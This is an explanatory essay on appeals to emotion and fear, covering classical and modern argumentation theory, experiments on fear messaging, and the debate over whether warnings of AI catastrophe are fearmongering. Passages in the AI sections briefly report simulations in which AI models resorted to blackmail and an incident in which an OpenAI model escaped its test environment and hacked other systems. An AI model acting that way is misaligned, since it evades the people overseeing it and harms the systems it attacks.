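# Appeals to Emotion and Fear in Arguments about AI Risk

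## What is an appeal to emotion, and when is it a fallacy?

An appeal to emotion is an attempt to persuade people by arousing a feeling such as fear, pity or anger. Logic textbooks long listed it as a fallacy, a common error of reasoning that can pass for a good argument. Other writers, from Aristotle to the Canadian logician Douglas Walton, held that some appeals to emotion are reasonable and that the difficulty is telling which ones. The question often comes up in the dispute over artificial intelligence, where critics say that people who warn of catastrophe are fearmongering.

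Everyday arguments appeal to a range of emotions. A salesman asks a couple to picture a burglar in their child's bedroom, and concludes that his alarm is the best on the market (fear). A driver tells the magistrate about his sick mother as proof that he was not speeding (pity). A member of a residents' committee urges the others to reject a bicycle shed because the man who proposed it was rude to them last year (spite). A manager answers a request for a four-day week by repeating it in a silly voice (ridicule). A man with a bad cough concludes that it must be nothing because he could not bear to be ill (hope). This last kind of appeal, which the man makes to himself, is usually called wishful thinking.

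These arguments are all bad because in each one a feeling replaces a reason that the conclusion needs. The burglar in the bedroom has no bearing on how this alarm compares with its rivals. But arousing a feeling cannot itself be the error, because some of these arguments become reasonable when the conclusion changes slightly. "Burglars have broken into four houses on this street since March, so think about an alarm" may frighten the couple just as much, but it is sensible. A magistrate who hears that the driver is his mother's only carer has a reason to let him keep his licence, though no reason to think he was driving slowly.

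### The Latin label and the textbook objection

The Latin name, *argumentum ad passiones*, goes back at least to the English minister Isaac Watts, whose textbook *Logic* was first published in 1725 and reached Oxford and Cambridge. Watts used the name for an argument meant to engage the hearers' passions on the speaker's side "rather than to convince the judgment". When a speaker did this in public, he called it *ad populum*, an appeal to the people. His wording is disapproving, but he listed the appeal as a kind of argument, alongside appeals to testimony and to authority, and discussed sophisms, false arguments that look like true ones, only in the next chapter.

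Latin names for appeals to particular feelings spread slowly. In *Logic and Misery*, a review of Walton's book on pity, Hansen (2000) reports that Walton traced the phrase *ad misericordiam* (an appeal to pity) to the *Edinburgh Review* of 1824 and found no logic textbook that used it before 1929.

The textbook objection to appeals to emotion is that how people feel about a claim has no bearing on whether it is true. Irving Copi, whose logic textbook was widely used in America, defined the appeal to pity as the fallacy of using pity to get a conclusion accepted. Brinton (1988), in *Appeal to the Angry Emotions*, noticed that Copi limited this definition to conclusions about "a question of fact rather than a matter of sentiment". This limit implies that some appeals to pity are legitimate, yet Copi gave no account of them and went on listing the appeal to pity as a fallacy of relevance. The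 objection is right about questions of fact, but much ordinary argument is about something else, such as what to do, whom to forgive or what to guard against.

### Aristotle on both sides

Both attitudes appear within a few pages of each other in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, a treatise on persuasion from the fourth century BC. In the opening chapter, Aristotle attacked handbook writers for teaching speakers to stir up prejudice, pity and anger, which have nothing to do with the facts of a case. He wrote that to work on a judge's feelings is to "warp a carpenter's rule before using it", and he praised courts, such as the Areopagus in Athens, that forbade speakers to wander from the point. But in the next chapter he named three means of persuasion that a speech can supply: the character of the speaker, the feelings of the audience, and the argument itself, later known as ethos, pathos and logos.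 He then devoted ten chapters of Book II to how particular emotions arise and how a speaker can produce them.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) surveys scholars' attempts to explain this apparent contradiction. Some blame a second author or a clumsy editor, while others suggest that Aristotle was close to Plato early on and later changed his mind. Lauritzen (2014), in *Persuading Through Pity and Fear*, argues that there is no real contradiction, because Aristotle condemns only feelings that are foreign to the subject. Appeals to such feelings were familiar enough in Athens for Aristophanes to mock them in his comedy *The Wasps*, in which a household puts its dog on trial and the defence brings in his puppies to whimper for him, although they have no bearing on whether he is guilty.

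A speaker can also arouse feeling without leaving the subject. Aristotle defined anger as a response to an undeserved slight, so a speaker who wants an angry audience can try to show that somebody slighted them and that they did not deserve it. That is a claim about the case, and opponents can dispute it. Lauritzen's reading seems the best available. It also fits the fact, noted in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, that Aristotle refers back in the second chapter to what he said about emotions in the first, with no sign that he saw a conflict.

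Aristotle gave fear a chapter of its own and defined it as the pain or agitation people feel when they picture a future evil that could ruin or badly hurt them. The evil has to seem close. Everyone knows they will die, he observed, but nobody is much troubled by it while death seems far off. People must also have "some faint expectation of escape", because those who think they are past saving grow callous, like men being flogged who are already nearly dead. As evidence, he noted that fear "sets us thinking what can be done", which nobody does when a case is hopeless. On this account, a frightened audience deliberates as long as a way out remains, a psychological claim that experimenters have since tested.

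Aristotle's advice to speakers follows from the definition. When an audience ought to be afraid, the speaker should make them feel that the danger is real by pointing to people like them, or stronger, whom it has already struck unexpectedly. He also thought people face danger calmly either because they have no experience of it or because they have the means to deal with it. An audience's calm is therefore poor evidence that it is safe, since passengers who have never seen a storm may look as relaxed as sailors who have come through twenty.

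### Walton's form of the appeal to fear

Aristotle left no test for sorting good appeals to fear from bad ones. Walton supplied one in *Scare Tactics* (2000), by writing out the argument that such an appeal contains. In the version that the communication scholar Beth Innocenti (2007) quotes in *Evaluating Fear Appeals*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If you do A, then B will happen.
2. B is a very bad outcome for you.
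3. B is so bad that it is likely to frighten you.

Therefore, you should not do A.

The argument's logical support comes entirely from the claims that A leads to B and that B is bad. Without the line about fright, it is an ordinary argument from negative consequences, like the reasoning by which people decide not to drive on bald tyres, and it is exactly as strong. Someone whom B would not frighten has the same reason to avoid A as someone whom it would. But if A does not lead to B, or if B would do no harm, being scared of B is no reason to refrain from A. The line about fright marks the argument as an appeal to fear and explains why people find it compelling.

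Walton held that someone who accepts the premises of such an inference is "rationally bound" to accept its conclusion, but only provisionally, since there may be a better way to reach the same goal. A listener can test the premises by asking how likely A is to lead to B and whether B is as bad as the speaker claims. A listener can also ask what Walton called critical questions, the standard challenges to an argument of a given form. Snoeck Henkemans (2001), reviewing *Scare Tactics*, mentions two of them: whether there are other ways to avoid the harm, and whether the recommended action has bad side effects. The couple with the salesman might ask whether a better lock would be enough, and whether an alarm would be worth having if their cat kept setting it off.

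Whether an appeal is a fallacy depends largely on how the speaker handles these questions. Walton (1992), in *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, sorted appeals to emotion into reasonable, weak and fallacious, and used 56 cases to show how often textbooks call an appeal fallacious too quickly. A reasonable appeal need not be conclusive. A weak one leaves critical questions unanswered, and a better-informed speaker might repair it. Calling an appeal fallacious is a much stronger charge, and Walton held that whoever makes it must prove it with evidence from the text and its context. In *Scare Tactics* he reserved the word for a systematic error or a deceptive tactic so severe that it defeats the purpose of the conversation. In Hansen's account of the theory, one sign of a fallacy is that the speaker blocks the critical questions. The salesman's appeal is weak if he has no figures on rival alarms.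 If the couple ask for the figures and he replies, "Can you put a price on your daughter?", the appeal becomes fallacious.

That reply can work because people habitually use a shortcut that Walton's *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments* (2010) describes as "If it is fearful, avoid taking steps to whatever might lead to it." The shortcut is clearly useful as a rule of thumb, but it lets people go from fear to action without considering how likely the harm is.

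### Kinds of conversation, warnings and threats

Walton also thought that the same appeal could be acceptable in one kind of conversation and fallacious in another. He distinguished six kinds: critical discussion, in which people try to settle a difference of opinion by argument, negotiation, deliberation, inquiry, information-seeking and the quarrel. Threats are normal in negotiation, where a union may say that it will strike, but they have no place in a critical discussion. When a critic cannot tell which kind of conversation is going on, Walton recommended saying that the appeal was fallacious if the conversation was supposed to be a critical discussion.

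Deigh (1995), in a critical study of *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, agreed that emotional appeals can be sound but rejected most of this framework. He argued that a fallacy is a defect in reasoning, which does not depend on the occasion. A circular argument that nobody spots might break a deadlock in a negotiation and leave both sides happy, but it would still be circular. Readers of a newspaper column are also not in dialogue with the columnist, and they can judge the argument without pretending to be. Deigh's position is the stronger one. Context matters because it shows what the speaker is trying to establish, and often whether the speaker is arguing at all. Once that is clear, whether the reasons support the conclusion does not depend on the setting or the audience.

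The difference between a warning and a threat does not depend on the dispute over dialogue types. In Walton's theory, a person who makes a threat commits to causing the harm unless the hearer complies, while in an ordinary appeal to fear the harm comes from elsewhere. *On The Concept "Argumentum Ad Baculum"* (2010), a conference paper on the supposed fallacy of appealing "to the stick", illustrates both with an example from the Greek historian Thucydides. The Athenians land on the island of Melos and threaten to attack its people unless they accept Athenian rule. The Melians warn that an attack will bring Sparta to their aid. This warning was acceptable in form, but its premise was false. Sparta did not save the Melians, and Athens killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

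A threat differs from a warning in that the speaker could remove the danger by backing down. The hearer of a threat wants to know whether the speaker means it, while the hearer of a warning wants to know whether the speaker is right. Deigh went further and denied that a bare threat is an argument at all. A robber with a gun gives his victim something to reason about, but so does a growling Doberman, and the dog is not making an argument.

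### The dam: arguments about fact and arguments about action

Suppose a town lies below an old dam, and a resident tells a council meeting that the dam is unsafe. She might argue, "If it collapsed, hundreds of us would drown, so the dam is weak." Or she might argue, "It could collapse, and hundreds of us would drown, so have it inspected." The two speeches would be equally frightening.

Her conclusion about the dam's condition does not follow, because the strength of concrete does not depend on how many people live downstream. *On The Concept "Argumentum Ad Baculum"* calls this error a reverse naturalistic fallacy, an inference from how desirable a claim is to how plausible it is. Wishful thinking is a more pleasant form of the same error, as in "a collapse would be unbearable, so the dam must be fine".

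The argument for an inspection is different, because the badness of an outcome is a proper reason for or against an action. Suppose the dam has a 1 in 100 chance of collapsing over the next ten years, and a collapse would kill 500 people. The expected toll is 500 × 1/100, or 5 deaths, which is more than enough to justify a few days of an engineer's time. If the town grew until a collapse would kill 5,000 people, the expected toll would rise to 50 and the case for inspecting would be ten times as strong, even though the chance of collapse would still be 1 in 100. The council can send for the engineer without believing that the dam is weak, so it would be a mistake to mock the council if the dam turned out to be sound.

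The argument about action still depends on the factual premise that the dam could collapse, and fear is not evidence for that premise. The resident needs evidence such as damp patches on the downstream face or a record of skipped repairs. How much she needs depends on what she asks for. A modest chance of disaster is enough to justify an inspection. Emptying the reservoir requires a stronger case because it could leave the town without water, which is the kind of side effect Walton's question is about.

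Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object really is as the emotion presents it. To fear something is to see it as dangerous, so fear of the dam is fitting if the dam is dangerous, whether or not the feeling is pleasant or useful. Deigh inferred that a flat description of a truly alarming situation misleads because it conveys that the situation is ordinary, a point the textbook objection misses. For example, an engineer who finds water running under the dam's foundations and reports it as if it were routine has misinformed the town.

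An appeal to emotion can go wrong in two ways. In Deigh's terms, the emotion may be inflated, as when a speaker calls a manageable risk "a potential disaster". He calls this alarmism and attributes the fault to a false premise, since the danger is relevant but smaller than the speaker claims. The emotion may instead be misplaced, meaning that it has no bearing on the conclusion, and only this kind of appeal commits the fallacy. His example is a defence lawyer who pleads against prison. If the lawyer exaggerates the client's illness, the sympathy is inflated, because prison is harder on the sick. If he dwells on the hard lives of the client's ancestors, the sympathy is misplaced. Similarly, a measurement can correct a resident who exaggerates the cracks in a dam, but if a resident describes a tsunami to prove that the dam leaks, the right reply is that the tsunami is irrelevant.

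Brinton proposed much the same test for anger. Anger passes if the stated reasons would, if true, justify both the feeling and its intensity. He applied the test to a speech that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave in England in 1846. Douglass wanted to make his audience indignant, and he spent nearly the whole speech describing what slaveholders did, documenting many of his descriptions. If they were true, indignation was the right response, and Douglass thought a decent person could hardly avoid it.

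### What a written-out argument leaves out

Innocenti objects that Walton's method evaluates an argument that nobody said. Her example is Patrick Henry, the revolutionary orator who opposed the United States Constitution at Virginia's ratifying convention in 1788. Walton's form reduces his speeches to a few lines: if you ratify, the country will be in peril; peril is very bad and frightening; so do not ratify. By one estimate, Henry spoke for as much as a quarter of the debate, and those lines leave out nearly all of what made him hard to ignore.

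Innocenti explains the force of Henry's appeal with the "blackmail-bond" model, which Jean Goodwin, another scholar of rhetoric, had developed for appeals to authority. The blackmail is pressure on the audience. Henry kept calling himself an unworthy advocate, though everyone in the hall knew him as a hero of the Revolution, so delegates who dismissed his fears risked looking unable to recognise good advice. He also said that he feared rule by people without virtue or judgement, so dismissing him without a hearing would have been a sign that his fear was already coming true. The bond is what the speaker puts at risk. Henry staked his reputation, with the delegates and with posterity, on the danger being real. He used this appeal to ask for time to deliberate. The request was shrewd as well as high-minded, since his side was a few votes short and needed the delay, but it still counts against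 the view that speakers use fear only to stop people thinking.

This account explains more fully than Walton's how a warning comes to be taken seriously. It also identifies something a listener can reasonably weigh, which is that a speaker who will look foolish if the danger proves imaginary has a motive to check first. That motive is some evidence of care, but it is weak evidence about the danger itself, since people stake their reputations in good faith on things that turn out to be false. Innocenti allows that logical cogency is one sign that an appeal deserves attention, but anyone deciding what to believe or do has to treat it as more than one sign among several. Henry's standing and skill gave the delegates good reason to hear him out. Whether they should then have voted against the Constitution depended on what ratifying it would lead to, how bad that would be, and what would follow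 if they refused, which are the points a listener applying Walton's test would question.

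## Does fear help or harm judgement about risk?

A frightening message can change what people do, what they believe, or how accurate their beliefs are, but it doesn't always change all three. Suppose the chance that the dam will collapse is 1 in 100, and the resident's speech raises her neighbours' estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The speech has changed their belief, but their estimate has gone from ten times too low to ten times too high. They might still sign her petition for an inspection, which would be sensible at any of the three figures. Experimenters have mostly measured actions and beliefs. Accuracy is harder to study because it requires knowing the true risk.

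### Fear and action

Aristotle thought that frightened people deliberate only while they can see a way out. The communication scholar Kim Witte built a similar idea into her extended parallel process model of 1992, a widely used theory of how people respond to frightening messages. Cummings (2012), in *Scaring The Public*, describes how it works:

1. People first weigh the threat. If it seems trivial or seems to concern somebody else, they ignore the message.
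2. If the threat seems serious and could affect them, they weigh the recommended action. They ask whether it would work (response efficacy) and whether they could manage it (self-efficacy).
3. If they answer yes to both, they try to control the danger by taking the action. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead, for example by denying that the danger is real.

A smoker who sees an X-ray of diseased lungs may throw his cigarettes away if he thinks he can quit, but if he has already failed to quit five times, he may decide that doctors exaggerate.

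Researchers had noticed such defences long before Witte. *Appeal to fear in health care* cites Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who reported in 1953 that people made anxious by a message might stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker or play down the threat. An early theory held that fear motivates people up to a point, beyond which they turn away. In Witte's model, people's response to a serious threat depends on whether they think they can do something about it.

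The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, which is a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. The experiments date from between 1962 and 2014 (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015) and compared people who received a fear appeal with a comparison group. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour together was modest, at *d* = 0.29, or 0.29 of a standard deviation. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one who had received the fear appeal would score higher about 58 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect.

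Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action was effective or that the audience could carry it out, as Witte's model predicts. They also worked better when they recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a lasting change of habit. Messages without a statement about efficacy still worked, but less well, and highly frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

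Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear itself. The messages probably did frighten people, since *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found a large effect on fear (*r* = .64) in experiments on road safety. But a frightening message usually contains information too. Someone who learns that smoking causes throat cancer has a reason to quit as well as a fright, and most of these experiments cannot separate the effects of the two.

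The Dutch health psychologists Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) objected that confronting people emotionally with the harm they risk changes their behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances", because people who doubt that they can cope react defensively. *Threatening communication*, an earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy (people's belief that they can cope) independently and measured what people did. In the six that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

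Six experiments are too few to settle whether fear without efficacy backfires or does little. But the critics are right that an average over attitudes, intentions and behaviour is a poor guide to behaviour alone. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal did not change how many people had a tetanus vaccination. The two camps' practical advice is also closer than their dispute suggests. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, a co-author of the larger meta-analysis, recommended against using fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

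Fear may encourage one behaviour but not another. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. A gloomy message about the consequences of warming increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other approach. The same message reduced the number of trees that participants earned for planting by working through a tedious task on screen.

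### Fear and estimates of risk

Fear also affects how likely people think a harm is. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, found that fearful people gave more pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people gave more optimistic ones. This held for people who were fearful or angry by temperament, and inducing fear or anger in experiments also made people's estimates differ. Lerner and Keltner explain this by arguing that fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, whereas anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. Both emotions are unpleasant, so a bad mood alone cannot explain the difference.

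These experiments measured beliefs, but a later one allows a rough check on their accuracy. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, studied 973 Americans in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear again raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them. On average, respondents put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack over the next year at about 1 in 5. That was far too high, since it would have meant more than 50 million Americans being hurt.

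In this case, fear made people's estimates of risk less accurate. Anger lowered their estimates, but it would have done so even if they had already been too low. Whether fear improves someone's judgement depends on whether they start by overestimating or underestimating the risk. Fear may well bring people closer to the truth if they have never been through a flood and assume they never will.

Fear can also make people stop attending to probability. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people concentrate on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. He drew partly on an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. Probability made much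 less difference when the risk was a painful electric shock, with people willing to pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

A town council that reacts the same way to a 1% and a 50% chance that its dam will collapse will either empty the reservoir too readily or order only an inspection when it should evacuate the town. Neglecting probability like this can therefore mislead people even when the danger is real and their fear of it is fitting.

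### Experiments with warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested critics' frequent claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

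The evidence on distraction was less clear, though it mostly went against the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this just missed significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

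This is good evidence that a few headlines do not crowd present harms out of an ordinary reader's mind, but much weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* points out that the experiments leave open whether such stories affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A ministry with one AI team may have to choose between two worries that a newspaper reader can hold at once.

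Longer reading can shift broader views of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little sign that it does. To check that a single sitting could change people's views at all, they gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. After reading it, the 97 people in the group's final sample had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether the packet changed their views on the risk of humans losing control of AI, which was one of its central themes.

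That test compared the same readers before and after, with no comparison group. The change in their view of AI's social impact is fairly convincing because they answered the same question both times. The change on safety testing is less convincing because Hou and colleagues used different questions before and after, and gave everyone the two sets in the same order, so the later questions may themselves have prompted gloomier answers. The experiment does not isolate fear either, because a reader who learns for the first time about the blackmail simulations has new information to consider. An earlier American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, also suggests that scary presentation matters less than content. Support for AI was lower among people who read a warning about a "Pandora's box" than among those who read about social progress, but pictures of menacing film robots made no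 difference.

The most dramatic figure comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where the median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Respondents gave their estimates on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience.

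The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. When Kestin and Soares took the midpoint of each range, the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers they could match, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

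The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median answer even before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present were in the matched sample, and there was no control group. The speaker and the moderator ran the survey, and some people may have felt they ought to look persuaded, although the answers were anonymous. The results show that a talk can change the views of interested newcomers on the day, but not whether they still thought the same a month later.

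Moving people to act seems harder. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, covering six themes, would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the strongest and the weakest. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. The method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked messages might persuade people. The study also did not ask participants to actually sign a petition or contact a representative.

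Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, think extinction messages fail partly because people defend themselves against reminders of death. They base this on terror management theory, which describes how people cope with knowing they will die. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death against a larger body of research, and the data supported none of them. Trippenbach and colleagues also raise a simpler possibility, that people find it hard to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. Another possibility, based on Witte's model, is that many listeners cannot see what they could do about it.

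None of these studies measured whether warnings made beliefs about AI more accurate, since nobody knows the true probability of catastrophe. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive bad argument would also raise confidence. A more useful experiment would compare equally frightening warnings backed by evidence of different strength. If people reacted just as strongly to a badly supported warning as to a well-supported one, they would be judging the risk by their fear instead of the evidence.

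A messaging firm came close to such a comparison by accident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans rated a script as they listened. In July the script backed its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Listeners who might have dismissed the danger as science fiction now took it seriously, and many were horrified. The firm also changed other parts of the script, gave no sample size and had no control group, so the result only weakly suggests that listeners were responding to evidence. Listeners in July had also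 supported all six proposed safety policies, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe.

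## Are warnings of AI catastrophe fearmongering?

Someone who calls a warning about AI "fearmongering" may mean that the danger is exaggerated, that the speaker is insincere or profits from fear, that the speaker is using fear in place of evidence, or that the fear does harm. Critics of AI warnings often make several of these claims at once, but each needs its own evidence. If a resident warns about cracks in a dam, an engineer's measurements could show that she exaggerates them, but not that she is lying about what she believes. She might also be sincere and right, and still cause a stampede.

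### From the Luddite Award to "fear-based marketing"

The accusation is older than today's chatbots. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours new technology, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, a physicist with no AI company to promote. It complained mostly that they were exaggerating and that scaring the public might harm research.

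Later critics said more about motives. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng listed what people could gain by spreading fear of AI. Investors may reason that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightened lawmakers may pass rules that burden a company's competitors or create work for firms that help others comply. Ng also described how someone might come to exaggerate without lying. A person who gives a mild warning may get attention and praise, give a stronger one, and then feel bound to stay consistent with it.

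In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fearmongering. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. In April 2026 Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. By September Altman was urging a slowdown himself.

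### Selling bomb shelters

Altman compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then sells people shelters. The comparison raises a real difficulty, because someone who gives an ordinary warning isn't the source of the danger. Anthropic had built Mythos and could have deleted it, so its announcement looks a little like a threat.

Deleting the model would have removed the danger only if nobody else was about to build one like it. Anthropic estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within about a month and did better on some tests. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI then offered a less restricted version only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Altman's company was soon limiting access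 to a similar model in a similar way, which supports Anthropic's claim that the danger did not depend on Anthropic alone, though a company that competes in a race also helps keep it going.

Anthropic did offer evidence in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April. It said that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and described three that programmers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos so that they could repair their software, with up to $100 million in free use. After that, it would charge them.

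Anthropic kept most of the evidence private, explaining that over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and that describing them would help attackers. For many of the flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint. When Anthropic releases a description, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the company did not write it afterwards.

By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), reviewers had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos rated high or critical in severity. Independent security firms did most of the checking. Of the flaws checked, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mythos was also the first model to complete both simulated cyberattacks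 that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and said that Anthropic's refusal to release details was "a big problem". Programmers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is fair. But the low repair rate is poor evidence that the flaws were imaginary, because outside firms had confirmed most of those they examined and volunteers had to do much of the repair work. On balance, Anthropic overestimated its lead and Mythos overrated many flaws, but Anthropic was right in its central warning that AI could now find dangerous flaws in large numbers.

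### What a motive can show

A person's motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false. A locksmith who warns of burglaries profits if people believe him, but that doesn't change the police figures on burglary. People often don't have such figures, though, and have to decide how much to trust him.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then its maker announces that it is. If the company would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the announcement triples the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9, and the reader should raise the estimate to 25%. If the company would say it 90% of the time either way, because fear sells, the announcement provides no evidence and the reader should stay at 10%. The motive is no reason to go below 10%, because it cancels only the company's testimony and not the reader's other evidence.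 The motive also stops mattering once the makers of OpenBSD have found and repaired the flaw for themselves, because nobody then needs the company's testimony about it.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport criticizes AI companies for warning of catastrophe while they keep building AI, a practice he calls "doom trolling". He compares it to Ford announcing that its trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less cautious manufacturers exist. He argues that the companies are in the wrong whatever their motive, because they must stop building if they believe their warnings and are profiting from the anxiety of millions if they don't.

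Newport's dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that a company sincerely believes both that the technology is dangerous and that others will build it less carefully. Newport dismisses this reasoning as an absurd excuse. It may be self-serving or mistaken, and outsiders are right to press the company on it, but that does not show that the fear is fake. Newport's argument is about how the companies should behave, and a warning can be true even if the company giving it does not act accordingly.

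There is also direct evidence about sincerity. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei talked on a podcast about getting AI organisations to cooperate on safety. He can hardly have invented the worry to sell a product he would not have for years. Money could still affect when and how Anthropic voices the worry now. The company filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

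The investor Azeem Azhar, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), proposed testing Anthropic's honesty by checking whether the risk appears in the prospectus it gives to investors. Leaving out extinction would be hard to explain, but including it would prove little, because companies list remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

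### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Some critics think warnings of AI catastrophe are backed by too little argument to test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to". They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work and that critics say will destroy the world. Their complaint is partly fair, since the movement's case is spread across thousands of blog posts, but the most widely read warning of 2026 was only seven posts long.

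On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The thread, which Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes at length, contains an argument that fits Walton's form for the appeal to fear:

1. If AI companies keep racing to build superintelligence that improves itself, it could kill everyone.
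2. No other human activity is as dangerous.
3. The prospect is frightening.

AI companies should not race, and researchers should "call for different conditions". Preventing a global race may even require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

There is fairly good evidence that companies are racing. Coxon had worked at both companies, and Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep companies building. Both were already using AI to automate parts of model development, though no laboratory had announced a system that could improve itself unaided.

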